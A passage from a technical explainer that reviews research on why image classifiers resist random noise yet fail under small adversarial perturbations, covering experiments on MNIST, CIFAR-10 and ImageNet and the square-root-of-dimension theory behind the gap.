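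Three of the other classifiers were linear. They misclassified 6.7, 10 and 21.2 per cent of clean training images, and 5.0, 10.1 and 18.3 per cent of images with noise at σ = 0.1, so there is no sign that this noise added any errors. Two of the noise figures are lower than the clean ones, perhaps because the researchers measured the errors under noise on a sample of the images. At σ = 0.3 the error rates were 15.6, 11.3 and 22.7 per cent, so only the first classifier clearly got worse. The sixth classifier, built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input), went from 0.57 per cent error on clean images to 0.8 per cent at σ = 0.1 and 3.1 per cent at σ = 0.3.

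Szegedy and colleagues also showed digits in much heavier noise, on which accuracy was 51 per cent. The caption gives the standard deviation of the noise as 1. Reading it as 0.1 would greatly overstate the harm from noise and contradict the paper's other results. None of the nine classifiers in the two experiments had an error rate above 18.3 per cent at σ = 0.1, or above 22.7 per cent at σ = 0.3. The caption also describes the noisy digits as hardly readable, which fits noise with a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white.

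At σ = 1, the noise was nominally about 16 times as large as the crafted perturbations in the same figure, and the classifier still labelled half the digits correctly. The paper does not mention clipping. If the researchers clipped the images, the noise that reached the classifier was about half its nominal size, and the ratio would be closer to eight.

These networks were small even in 2013, and MNIST is an easy dataset. For AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 crafted examples, less than two grey levels per channel. The attack also had to produce one particular wrong label, "ostrich", which is harder than producing any error. They gave no noise result for AlexNet, but the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.08, about 12 times the size of that crafted distortion.

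### Random perturbations up to ten times the size of an attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the gap separately for each image. For each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as aeroplane and cat, they trained a small convolutional network to tell the two apart. The networks averaged 94.1 per cent accuracy on test images.

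The experiment had three steps:

1. For each correctly classified image, compute the gradient of the loss once and scale it to an L2 norm of 1. Move the image in that direction by 100 evenly spaced distances from 0 to 5, and record the shortest one that changes the answer.
2. Draw 2,000 random perturbations and scale them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that distance.
3. Count the image as susceptible to random perturbation at a given size if any one of the 2,000 draws changes the answer.

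The attack succeeded on between 70 and nearly 100 per cent of the correctly classified test images, depending on the pair. The text gives the average as 79.5 per cent, but the 45 published entries average about 90 per cent. The random test used only images on which the attack had succeeded. The next table summarises the published test results, with averages over all 45 pairs.

| Size relative to the attack | Average share of images susceptible | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
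|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.05% | 0% | 0.26% |
| 2 times | 0.2% | 0% | 1.47% |
| 5 times | 3.6% | 0.10% | 16.57% |
| 10 times | 27.8% | 4.73% | 58.79% |

Each pair had 2,000 test images, and an average of about 1,700 went on to the random test. Random perturbations the same size as the attack's caused errors on an average of 0.05 per cent of these images, which is fewer than one image per pair, even though each image was tested 2,000 times. At ten times the size, random perturbations caused errors on more than a quarter of the images. The rate varied widely between pairs and was lowest for deer and horse and highest for dog and truck.

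The random draws came from a uniform distribution inside a ball, not from a Gaussian, but this makes little difference in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all the ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every draw has nearly the maximum length. The direction of each draw is as random as that of Gaussian noise. A draw of length r therefore behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = r/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

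The counting rule makes a larger difference, because one failure in 2,000 draws was enough to count an image as misclassified. Sutton and colleagues give two examples at ten times the attack size. The noise changed the answer in 83 of the 2,000 draws (4.15 per cent) for a picture of a cat, and in 4 draws (0.2 per cent) for an aeroplane. (The paper's printed percentages are a hundred times too small.) A standard noise test with one draw per image would usually record both images as correct, so the 27.8 per cent in the table is much higher than the error rate such a test would report at the same size.

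Noise ten times as long as the attack can differ widely in absolute level, as the same two images show. The cat needed an attack of length 1.94, so noise ten times as long has σ = 0.35, which hides most of the picture. The aeroplane needed an attack of length only 0.39, so the corresponding noise has σ = 0.07 and looks like faint grain.

The gradient attack concentrated its change in relatively few pixels, and the largest change to any channel in the cat image was 0.19. Gaussian noise of equal L2 norm would typically have a largest change of only about 0.13, whereas with a sign attack the noise would have the larger maximum. Matching the L∞ norm here would make the noise's L2 norm only about 1.5 times the attack's. Even at twice the attack's L2 norm, random draws caused errors on only 0.2 per cent of images.

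Two choices in the experiment probably make noise look stronger relative to gradient-based attacks than it is. The attack followed a single gradient in a straight line, so an attack that recalculates the gradient could find shorter perturbations. Sutton and colleagues also did not clip the noisy pixels when they tested the networks, so the noise kept its full length and moved some values outside the valid range.

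### Larger images and more classes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment in the journal version of the paper, which has the same title. For the smaller datasets, they report medians over only some of the two-class problems, nine for each ten-class dataset and five for a six-class set of German traffic signs. At ten times the attack size, at least one of 2,000 random draws succeeded on a median of 57.4 per cent of susceptible images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures, and 36.1 per cent of those from the traffic sign set. The median for CIFAR-10 was 40.6 per cent, compared with an average of 27.8 per cent over all 45 pairs of classes, so the choice of pairs affects these summaries.

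They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks on 20,480 photographs. The gradient attack succeeded on 94.2 per cent of correctly classified images for ResNet-50 and 97.1 per cent for VGG19. Of the images on which the attack succeeded, random perturbations ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 1.4 per cent for VGG19. A change to any of the other 999 labels counted as an error, which should have made errors easier to find than in a two-class problem.

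The ImageNet images have 150,528 values each (d), compared with 784 for Fashion-MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The much lower rates on ImageNet fit the theoretical expectation that the gap grows with √d. But the networks and their training also differed, so image size may not be the only cause.

### Newer and adversarially trained models

*ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy curves for both an attack and Gaussian noise in few-shot classification, where a network must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. The test had five classes with five examples each, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The images were 84 by 84 pixel colour photographs. The table compares a version trained without perturbed images to one trained on both adversarial examples and Gaussian noise, each at a strength of 0.05.

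| ε or σ | Attack, ordinary training | Noise, ordinary training | Attack, robust training | Noise, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50.5% | 87.6% | 78.0% | 88.1% |
| 0.20 | 37.5% | 85.2% | 70.3% | 84.3% |
| 0.30 | 35.6% | 83.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% |

At 0.30, the attack left the ordinary network 47 percentage points less accurate than noise did. After robust training, the gap narrowed to 18 points, almost entirely because accuracy under attack improved. Accuracy in noise was already high and changed little.

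At equal values of σ and ε, the noise and the attack have the same L2 size only if ε is the budget of a sign attack, as the paper's discussion of FGSM suggests. If ε were an L2 length, the noise would be about 145 times as long as the attack. The published σ labels for the ordinary network also contain misprints, including a value of 0.53 in a series that should stop at 0.30. The table above uses the levels that Lee and colleagues give in the text, so the comparison at each level is less certain than the overall pattern.

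The attack also looks weak. An L∞ budget of 0.30 allows every channel to change by up to 76 grey levels, and a well-optimised attack of that size would normally leave an undefended network with almost no accuracy, but here the network kept 35.6 per cent. The true gap between noise and attack is therefore probably larger for the ordinary network, and part of the robust network's score may also be due to the weak attack. The experiment used ResNet-12, an established convolutional design, to extract features, so it is a poor guide to large transformer models.

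Other results also suggest that higher clean accuracy does not by itself protect against attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared LeNet with the much larger WideResNet-28-10. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but lost accuracy faster as the attack budget grew.

Adversarial training also protects less as the attack budget grows. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, an adversarially trained LeNet kept only 28.0 per cent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 40/255, and an adversarially trained fully connected network kept 20.1 per cent. A claim that adversarial training narrows the gap is therefore incomplete without the attack budget used.

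### When noise does as much damage as an attack

Very large noise can do more damage than a small attack. Gaussian noise at the highest severity in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.38) has about 12 times the L2 norm of a sign attack with a budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network could plausibly score lower in that noise than under the attack, but this would be because the noise is so much larger.

Images very close to the decision boundary are a more genuine exception, because almost any perturbation with a component in the right direction can push them across. Such images may account for some of the rare failures at equal size in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The attack tried distances in steps of about 0.05, so an image much closer to the boundary than that would still be recorded as needing an attack of length 0.05. Random noise of that length would have a reasonable chance of pushing the image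 across. Sutton and colleagues also construct a mathematical model in which typical images move closer to the boundary as d increases and the failure rate under random noise no longer falls towards zero.

The gap can also look smaller than it is because the attack fails to find errors that exist. An ideal attack with an L2 budget cannot cause fewer errors than noise within the same budget, since that noise is one of the perturbations available to the attack. If noise causes more errors under those conditions, the attack has failed to optimise. This does not strictly hold for a sign attack with ε = σ, because the noise changes some pixels by more than the L∞ budget allows.

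Yadav and colleagues found that standard gradient-based attacks clearly failed against Laplacian random-feature classifiers, leaving accuracy high even at very large budgets. These classifiers approximate a kernel machine, which classifies an image by its weighted similarity to the training images. They do this by passing the image through a large set of random wave-like functions. Some of the functions oscillate so fast that the gradient at a point is little help in predicting the loss a short distance away. SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, lowered accuracy substantially.

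In the same experiments, a kernel machine trained with logistic loss and a Gaussian similarity function kept 73.4 per cent accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 without adversarial training, far more than the adversarially trained networks. Tests with SPSA found no sign that misleading gradients were responsible. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks, which were designed for neural networks, may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this is unlikely. If the score is accurate, the gap between noise and attacks depends on the type of classifier as well as on the number of channels in the image.

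## Why does random noise miss errors that lie close to the image?

Random noise misses nearby errors because its length is spread over thousands of directions, and the nearest error lies in only one of them. An attack can put its whole length into that direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, only about 1/55 of the length of Gaussian noise typically points in any given direction. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance to it and the typical size of the noise in that direction determine the error rate under noise exactly.

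### A flat boundary

Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly and its decision boundary is a flat surface at distance r. Let u be the unit vector that points from x straight towards the boundary. Any perturbation δ consists of a part along u, of size u·δ, and a part parallel to the boundary. Moving parallel to the boundary brings the image no closer to it, so the label changes only if u·δ exceeds r. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is r times u, which has length r.

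For Gaussian noise, u·δ is the sum u₁δ₁ + … + u_dδ_d. Each term is normal with mean zero and variance σ²uᵢ². The terms are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²) = σ², since u has length 1. The noise component toward the boundary therefore has standard deviation σ, however many channels the image has. The probability that it exceeds r is Φ(−r/σ).

Dimension matters because the full noise vector has length σ√d. If the noise is as long as the attack, then σ = r/√d, and the boundary is √d standard deviations away. The table shows this calculation for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072, √d = 55.4) with a boundary at r = 0.25.

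| σ | Noise length | Length relative to the attack | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 | 0.25 | 1 | about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ |
| 0.025 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 11 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.107 | 6.0 | 24 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 55 | 16% |

Random noise of the same length as the attack essentially never causes an error, and noise must be about 24 times as long as the attack to produce an error rate of 1 per cent. The error rate cannot exceed 50 per cent however large the noise is, because half of all draws point away from the boundary.

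When the noise is a fixed multiple of the attack's length, the error rate also falls very quickly as images get larger. Noise ten times as long as the attack causes an error with probability Φ(−√d/10). That is 0.3 per cent for an MNIST digit, about one in 70 million for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 10⁻³²⁹ for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

### Why an attack adds up and noise cancels

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explains the attacker's advantage using a linear classifier with weights w, whose score changes by w·η when a perturbation η is added to the input. If the attacker moves every channel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, channel i adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so no contribution is negative. The total change is εmd, where m is the average absolute weight and d is the number of channels. For a given m, doubling the number of channels doubles the effect, although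 no channel changes by more than ε.

If each channel's change instead has a random sign, some contributions raise the score and others lower it, so most of them cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the total is typically about εm√d. Similarly, in 3,072 coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 55. An attacker can choose every sign, which is like setting every coin to heads and makes the difference 3,072.

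Noise is weak because the spread of its effect grows only with √d, while the attack's effect grows with d. The noise's zero average effect alone does not explain this, since a quantity with a zero average can still vary widely.

In the example with r = 0.25 and equal weights, a sign attack reaches the boundary by changing each channel by 0.0045, just over one grey level. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general formula for a classifier that answers with the sign of the score w·x. Each channel moves by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, in the direction that pushes the score toward the opposite sign. This changes the score from w·x to −w·x.

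For a linear classifier, the sign attack is the worst possible perturbation within an L∞ budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested it on a linear model, logistic regression, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25.

They argue that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason. ReLU networks behave largely linearly, which makes them easier to train, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their near-linear range. The success of a one-step attack that treats the loss as linear supports this view, but doesn't show that the decision boundary stays flat over the much greater distances that noise covers.

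*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist whenever the boundary lies close to the data, and that high dimension is not the cause. It illustrates this with images that have only two degrees of freedom, where infinitely many lines separate the two classes.

The calculation for a flat boundary is compatible with this objection. It explains why random noise rarely finds a nearby error in high dimensions, but not why the error is nearby. The data and the training determine r, while the dimension determines how much longer than r the noise has to be. In two dimensions, noise as long as the attack would cross the boundary in about 8 per cent of draws, so a noise test would soon find the error.

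### The √d result for linear classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the gap grows with √d for every linear classifier with two labels. They drew noise uniformly from the surface of a sphere around the image, which is close to where Gaussian noise falls anyway. Their measure of noise robustness is the largest radius at which at most a share p of the draws changes the answer. For p below 1/12, they showed that

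√d / √(2 ln(2/p)) ≤ (noise robustness) / (distance to the boundary) ≤ √d / √(1 − 12p),

where both quantities are averages over the data. At p = 1 per cent, the ratio lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The calculation above puts it at 0.43√d.

They also constructed a toy problem in which a perfectly accurate classifier has a boundary very close to every image. Each picture contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is very slightly brighter in the vertical class and darker in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels is always right on these pictures even though it ignores the line's direction, but a faint change in overall brightness makes it misclassify the picture.

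Random noise rarely changes overall brightness much, because its values average out. When the brightness difference was scaled to keep the decision boundary at a distance of 0.1, noise on a picture of 2,500 pixels needed a length at least 15 times that distance to cause a 1 per cent error rate.

Fawzi and colleagues then measured both quantities on real images with support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary to leave a wide gap between the classes. The quadratic and cubic versions have curved boundaries. The distances are small because the researchers scaled each image to a length of 1. The last two columns show calculated values, the ratio of the published averages and the flat-boundary value √d/2.33.

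| Task | SVM | Average distance to the boundary | Noise length at 1% errors | Ratio | Flat-boundary ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 12 |
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 24 |
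| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 24 |

The results for the linear classifiers match the calculation, as expected, and those for the curved classifiers come within about 15 per cent of it. The CIFAR-10 ratios are less precise than they look because the published distances have only one significant figure.

### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to neural networks and to perturbations between random and worst-case. They restricted the attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, but allowed the best perturbation within it. This is an ordinary attack when m = d, and when m = 1 the attacker can only move along one random line.

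For a flat boundary, the rule follows from the projection of u onto a random m-dimensional subspace, which has length about √(m/d). Each unit of movement within the subspace brings the image at most about √(m/d) units closer to the boundary, so the shortest successful perturbation has length about r√(d/m). An attacker confined to 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

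The rule is precise when m is in the hundreds, because chance differences between subspaces are then small. It is loose for a single line (m = 1), which may run almost parallel to the boundary. For a single line, at the confidence setting plotted in the paper, the theorem's constants give a range of about 0.3√d to 33√d.

A curved boundary can make the flat calculation inaccurate, because a successful random perturbation moves the image a long way sideways. At a sideways distance ℓ, a boundary with radius of curvature ρ has bent away from its flat approximation by about ℓ²/(2ρ). For a successful random perturbation, ℓ is about r√(d/m), so the bend is about r²d/(2mρ). The flat calculation holds only if the bend is much smaller than r, which means that r/ρ must be much smaller than 2m/d.

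The curvature condition in the 2016 theorem has the same form:

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/d).

Here κ is the curvature of the boundary between two classes. Fawzi and colleagues define it by fitting the largest ball they can against each side of the boundary at each point, then taking 1 over the radius of the smallest ball. The factor ζ₂ is close to 1 for large m and rises steeply for small m. When the condition holds for every class whose boundary is near enough to matter, the ratio is √(d/m) within constant factors, with high probability. Sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate the condition, since it applies to each pair of classes separately.

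The condition is strict. When m is 1 per cent of d, the radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction on a CIFAR-10 image, it must be at least 15,000 times that distance, and much more once the true value of ζ₂ is included. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that doesn't meet it may still follow the √d rule.

Even slight curvature can have a large effect on the error rate. In the earlier example, with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.107, a flat boundary gives 1 per cent errors. If the boundary instead curves around the image in every direction with a radius of 71, it is 0.25 closer by the time the noise has moved the image 6 units sideways, and the error rate is about 50 per cent. If it curves away from the image by the same amount, the error rate is below two in a million. The effect depends on the average curvature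 over all sideways directions, so a boundary that bends sharply in only a few of them, or towards the image in some and away in others, can still give about the same error rate as a flat one.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule on four convolutional networks, using 1,000 images and a new random subspace for each. The table shows the mea­sured ratio divided by the predicted ratio, with its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

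| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is very good, but the test stops at m/d = 1/100, where the predicted perturbation is only ten times as long as the attack. On ImageNet, a subspace of that size still has about 1,500 dimensions. The table therefore does not test single random directions, for which the rule predicts a perturbation about 55 times as long as the attack on CIFAR-10 and 390 times as long on ImageNet. For that case the paper gives only one example, a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F labelled an artichoke after heavy random noise was added.

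The direct evidence on curvature is also limited. The researchers considered κ too hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the direction of the shortest attack and one random direction. Apart from the corners between classes, the boundary looked almost straight. In one of the three settings they plotted, the curvature of the slices was low enough to satisfy the condition at m/d = 1/1,000. But the theorem depends on the largest curvature anywhere on the boundary, and a slice can miss curvature in other directions.

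### Other kinds of noise

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers Gaussian noise with any variances and correlations. Only the variance along u matters, for the same reason as before. If the noise has an average squared length of 1 and a standard deviation of s along u, the ratio of noise size to attack size is about 1/s times a factor that depends on the failure rate. Independent noise with equal variance in every channel has s = 1/√d, which gives the √d rule again.

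When noise is confined to 100 directions with equal variance in each, its effect depends on the classifier. The ratio is only about 10 if u lies in the span of those directions, but the noise never changes the answer if u is perpendicular to all of them. A boundary with no particular relation to the noise directions gives a ratio near √d.

Franceschi and colleagues also studied uniform noise within an L∞ budget, where the ratio is about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is close to √d when the weights are similar in size. It is about 1 for a linear classifier that uses only one channel, because the attacker can't combine small changes across many channels.

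For neural networks, a weaker condition replaces the one on curvature. The part of the boundary within reach of the noise only has to stay between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image. The bounds for a linear classifier then change by no more than the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ. This condition allows the boundary to have kinks, which are common in ReLU networks.

Their experiments do test fully random noise. They fitted one constant on a linear digit classifier and used it unchanged to predict how much noise would make VGG-19 misclassify 200 ImageNet photographs in 1.5 per cent of draws. The predictions were accurate for every type of uniform noise tested. For noise measured by its L2 norm, the formula predicts that failure rate when the noise is about 0.5√d times as long as the attack, or roughly 200 times. This is better evidence for the √d rule in a deep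 network than the 2016 table, although it comes from one network and few images.

A second experiment added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. For a failure rate of 15 per cent, the theory predicted a ratio between 0.5√d and 2√d. VGG-19's ratios mostly fell within that range, but the network tolerated more noise than predicted on images with large white areas. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so noise in them does not point in a typical direction relative to the boundary.

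The same theory explains why classifiers tolerate coarse rounding. Storing an image with fewer grey levels adds an error that behaves much like uniform noise. As the theory predicted, VGG-19's labels for most images stayed the same when the images were stored with as few as 3 bits.

### The two-ball model and the role of the margin

The √d results start from an image at a known distance from the boundary. They don't explain how a classifier can be accurate, have an error close to almost every image, and still hardly ever fail in noise. Sutton and colleagues address this by modelling the data as well as the classifier. In their model, each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the boundary is a flat plane midway between the two centres. The margin, g, is the distance from each centre to the plane. If g is 0.1, the balls overlap heavily.

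In high dimensions the overlap hardly matters. The position of a random point in such a ball along any one axis has a standard deviation of only about 1/√d, or 0.018 when d = 3,072. The following figures assume the points are spread uniformly through each ball and g = 0.1.

- The classifier gets about one point in 70 million wrong, since an error requires a deviation of 5.5 standard deviations.
- About 99.9 per cent of points lie within 0.16 of the boundary, so an attack of that length succeeds on nearly all of them.
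- Random perturbations of length 0.5 cause an error about once in 3 million draws, and those of length 1 about once in 23,000.

With the 150,528 channels of a 224 by 224 photograph, the last of these rates falls to about 10⁻¹⁶⁵.

Sutton and colleagues proved that accuracy, vulnerability to small attacks and stability under random perturbations all approach certainty exponentially fast as d grows. They also proved that, in this model, the gradient of the loss points exactly along the shortest route to the boundary. An attacker with access to the gradient can therefore immediately find an error that would take exponentially many random draws to find.

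The theorems don't require uniform data, but they limit how concentrated the data can be. The density can be at most Aᵈ times the uniform density, for some constant A, and the bounds weaken by the same factor. With g = 0.1, the bounds are uninformative unless A is below about 1.005. Real photographs are smooth and highly structured, so they probably occupy a far smaller part of the space than this limit allows. The 2024 version of the paper includes more general theorems that make no assumption about the data and allow the boundary to be a moderately warped plane.

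Sutton and colleagues show that the result depends on the margin by using a second model, in which each class fills one half of a single ball and the boundary runs between the halves with no gap. The classifier is again perfect, but a typical point now lies only about 0.7/√d from the boundary. That distance shrinks with d at the same rate as the part of the noise that points towards the boundary, so extra dimensions no longer protect the classifier. For uniform data, perturbations of length 0.1 cause errors in about 3 per cent of draws in any high dimension. In a simulation with 10,000 points, the researchers also found a substantial failure rate that changed little with d.

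Noise therefore misses nearby errors when the margin is much larger than the part of the noise that points towards the boundary, but much smaller than the noise's total length. This also counts against one common explanation of adversarial examples. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes toy models in which a flat boundary divides a high-dimensional sphere and nearly every point on the sphere lies very close to the boundary. Random noise would easily find errors in such a model, as it does with the two half-balls, so the model cannot explain why real classifiers tolerate noise so well.

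### Where real networks depart from the theory

Some measurements are inconsistent with a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.3 to MNIST images and made a network much less accurate by keeping only the part of the noise that lay along 100 directions. This could not happen with a single flat boundary, because removing part of the noise cannot increase its variance along u. The network's boundary must therefore have been far from flat over the distance that the noise covered.

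In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Sutton and colleagues also found more errors than a flat boundary would produce. With noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, a flat boundary would produce about one error in 70 million draws. Yet in the median two-class problem, about 41 per cent of the test images that had fooled the classifier under attack were also misclassified in at least one of 2,000 random draws. Their one-step attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary, or the boundary may curve towards the image. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

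Curvature can also make noise less effective than the theory predicts. Fawzi and colleagues excluded SVMs with a Gaussian similarity function from their noise measurements because these classifiers often assigned one class to small pockets and the rest of the space to the other. Adding noise to an image outside the pockets may never move it into one, at any σ, although an attacker could still reach a pocket nearby.

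Clipped noise can only darken a white pixel and brighten a black one, so every draw lowers the contrast of the image. This loss of contrast doesn't cancel across channels. If lower contrast moves an image towards the boundary, clipped noise can cause more errors than Φ(−r/σ) predicts.

A classifier with more than two classes has more boundaries that the noise might cross. With 1,000 labels and flat boundaries, the error probability is at most 999 times Φ(−r/σ), where r is the distance to the nearest boundary. That factor can matter when the noise is large, but it makes no practical difference to a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

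The evidence that boundaries are nearly flat comes from a few convolutional networks. Franceschi and colleagues examined slices through the boundary of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, and also found very little curvature along random directions. These 2016 and 2018 studies used only convolutional networks with ordinary training, so the results may not carry over to large transformers or adversarially trained networks.

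## Does the error rate in noise reveal how close the nearest error is?

It does if the decision boundary is close to flat. The flat-boundary formula gives the error rate in noise for a known distance, and Ford and colleagues use it in reverse. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies at level σ are errors, the nearest error to the clean image lies at distance

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative for any μ below one half. For μ = 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

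The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6 the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

They conclude that we should expect classifiers that make errors in noise to have adversarial examples, without assuming anything strange about the decision boundary. The formula shows that the two kinds of error occur together when the boundary is flat, but not that one causes the other.

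### The test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with ordinary training, one trained with Gaussian noise and one with adversarial training. The other two were ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one trained with noise. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts.

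The adversarially trained network departed from the line the most. Its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate in noise implied.

The plots show medians for groups of 50 images, which hides some of the scatter between images. The PGD search stopped at a distance of 1. If the boundary is flat, any image that needs noise above σ = 0.43 to reach a 1 per cent error rate would have its nearest error beyond that limit, so the test can't check the formula for these images. PGD may also miss the nearest error, and the true distance would then be shorter than the one plotted.

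Ford and colleagues also give figures for single images. The predicted distances below come from the formula.

| Image | σ | Noisy copies with the wrong label | Predicted distance | Distance PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first example | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet panda, mislabelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

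The paper's own prediction for the frog example is 0.081. That would fit an error rate of 2.1 per cent, so one of the two published figures is probably a misprint.

The panda is a less clear success than the table suggests. PGD targeted the "poodle" label there. When the researchers allowed any wrong label, PGD found an error ("indri", a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put about 38 per cent of the noisy copies on the wrong side. The published figures don't include the share labelled "indri", so it is unclear whether noise produces many errors here or the formula fails badly.

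For the first CIFAR-10 example, Ford and colleagues also averaged a large number of the errors that noise had produced around the image. The average was itself an error, only 0.33 from the clean image, although a typical noisy copy at that σ is 2.8 away. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise unrelated to the error and keeps the part that the errors share, which on a flat boundary points straight at the nearest error. Enough random errors can therefore reveal the direction of an attack as well as its approximate length.

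### What the isoperimetric inequality guarantees

There is a related result that requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary, but it concerns the noisy images. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in the form that Ford and colleagues use, applies to any error set that contains a share μ of an image's noisy copies. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as before. (If μ is one half or more, the median distance is zero, since at least half the copies are already errors.)

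To see where the bound comes from, take the error set and enlarge it by adding every point within a distance t. The inequality states that a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface, gains the least probability from this. For any other error set of the same probability,

P(distance to the nearest error ≤ t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives the bound on the median. With μ = 1 per cent and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6 per cent are within 0.5.

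Ford and colleagues compared this bound with their five networks. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and took the median distance to an error. The medians were already close to the maximum the bound allows. To move errors much farther from noisy images, a training method would therefore have to reduce the error rate in noise to almost zero. For example, a median distance of 1 at σ = 0.1 requires an error rate no higher than about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

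The inequality gives no such guarantee for the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond that. At σ = 0.1, about 1 per cent of noisy copies land in the outer region, and half of all noisy copies are within 0.17 of it, as the inequality requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance given by the flat-boundary formula.

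The opposite case, which matters more for security, is that a tiny pocket of errors could lie 0.05 from the clean image and noise would almost never land in it. Errors in noise prove that there are errors near noisy images, but a classifier could make no errors in noise and still have some near the clean image.

### How little a clean result rules out

A noise test on a single image uses a limited number of draws, which weakens the conclusion further. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no errors, setting this probability to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image fingerprints against evasion, uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which extends this calculation to tests with some errors.

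The table converts the limit into a distance at σ = 0.1. A flat boundary closer than the distance shown would produce at least one error in 95 per cent of such tests.

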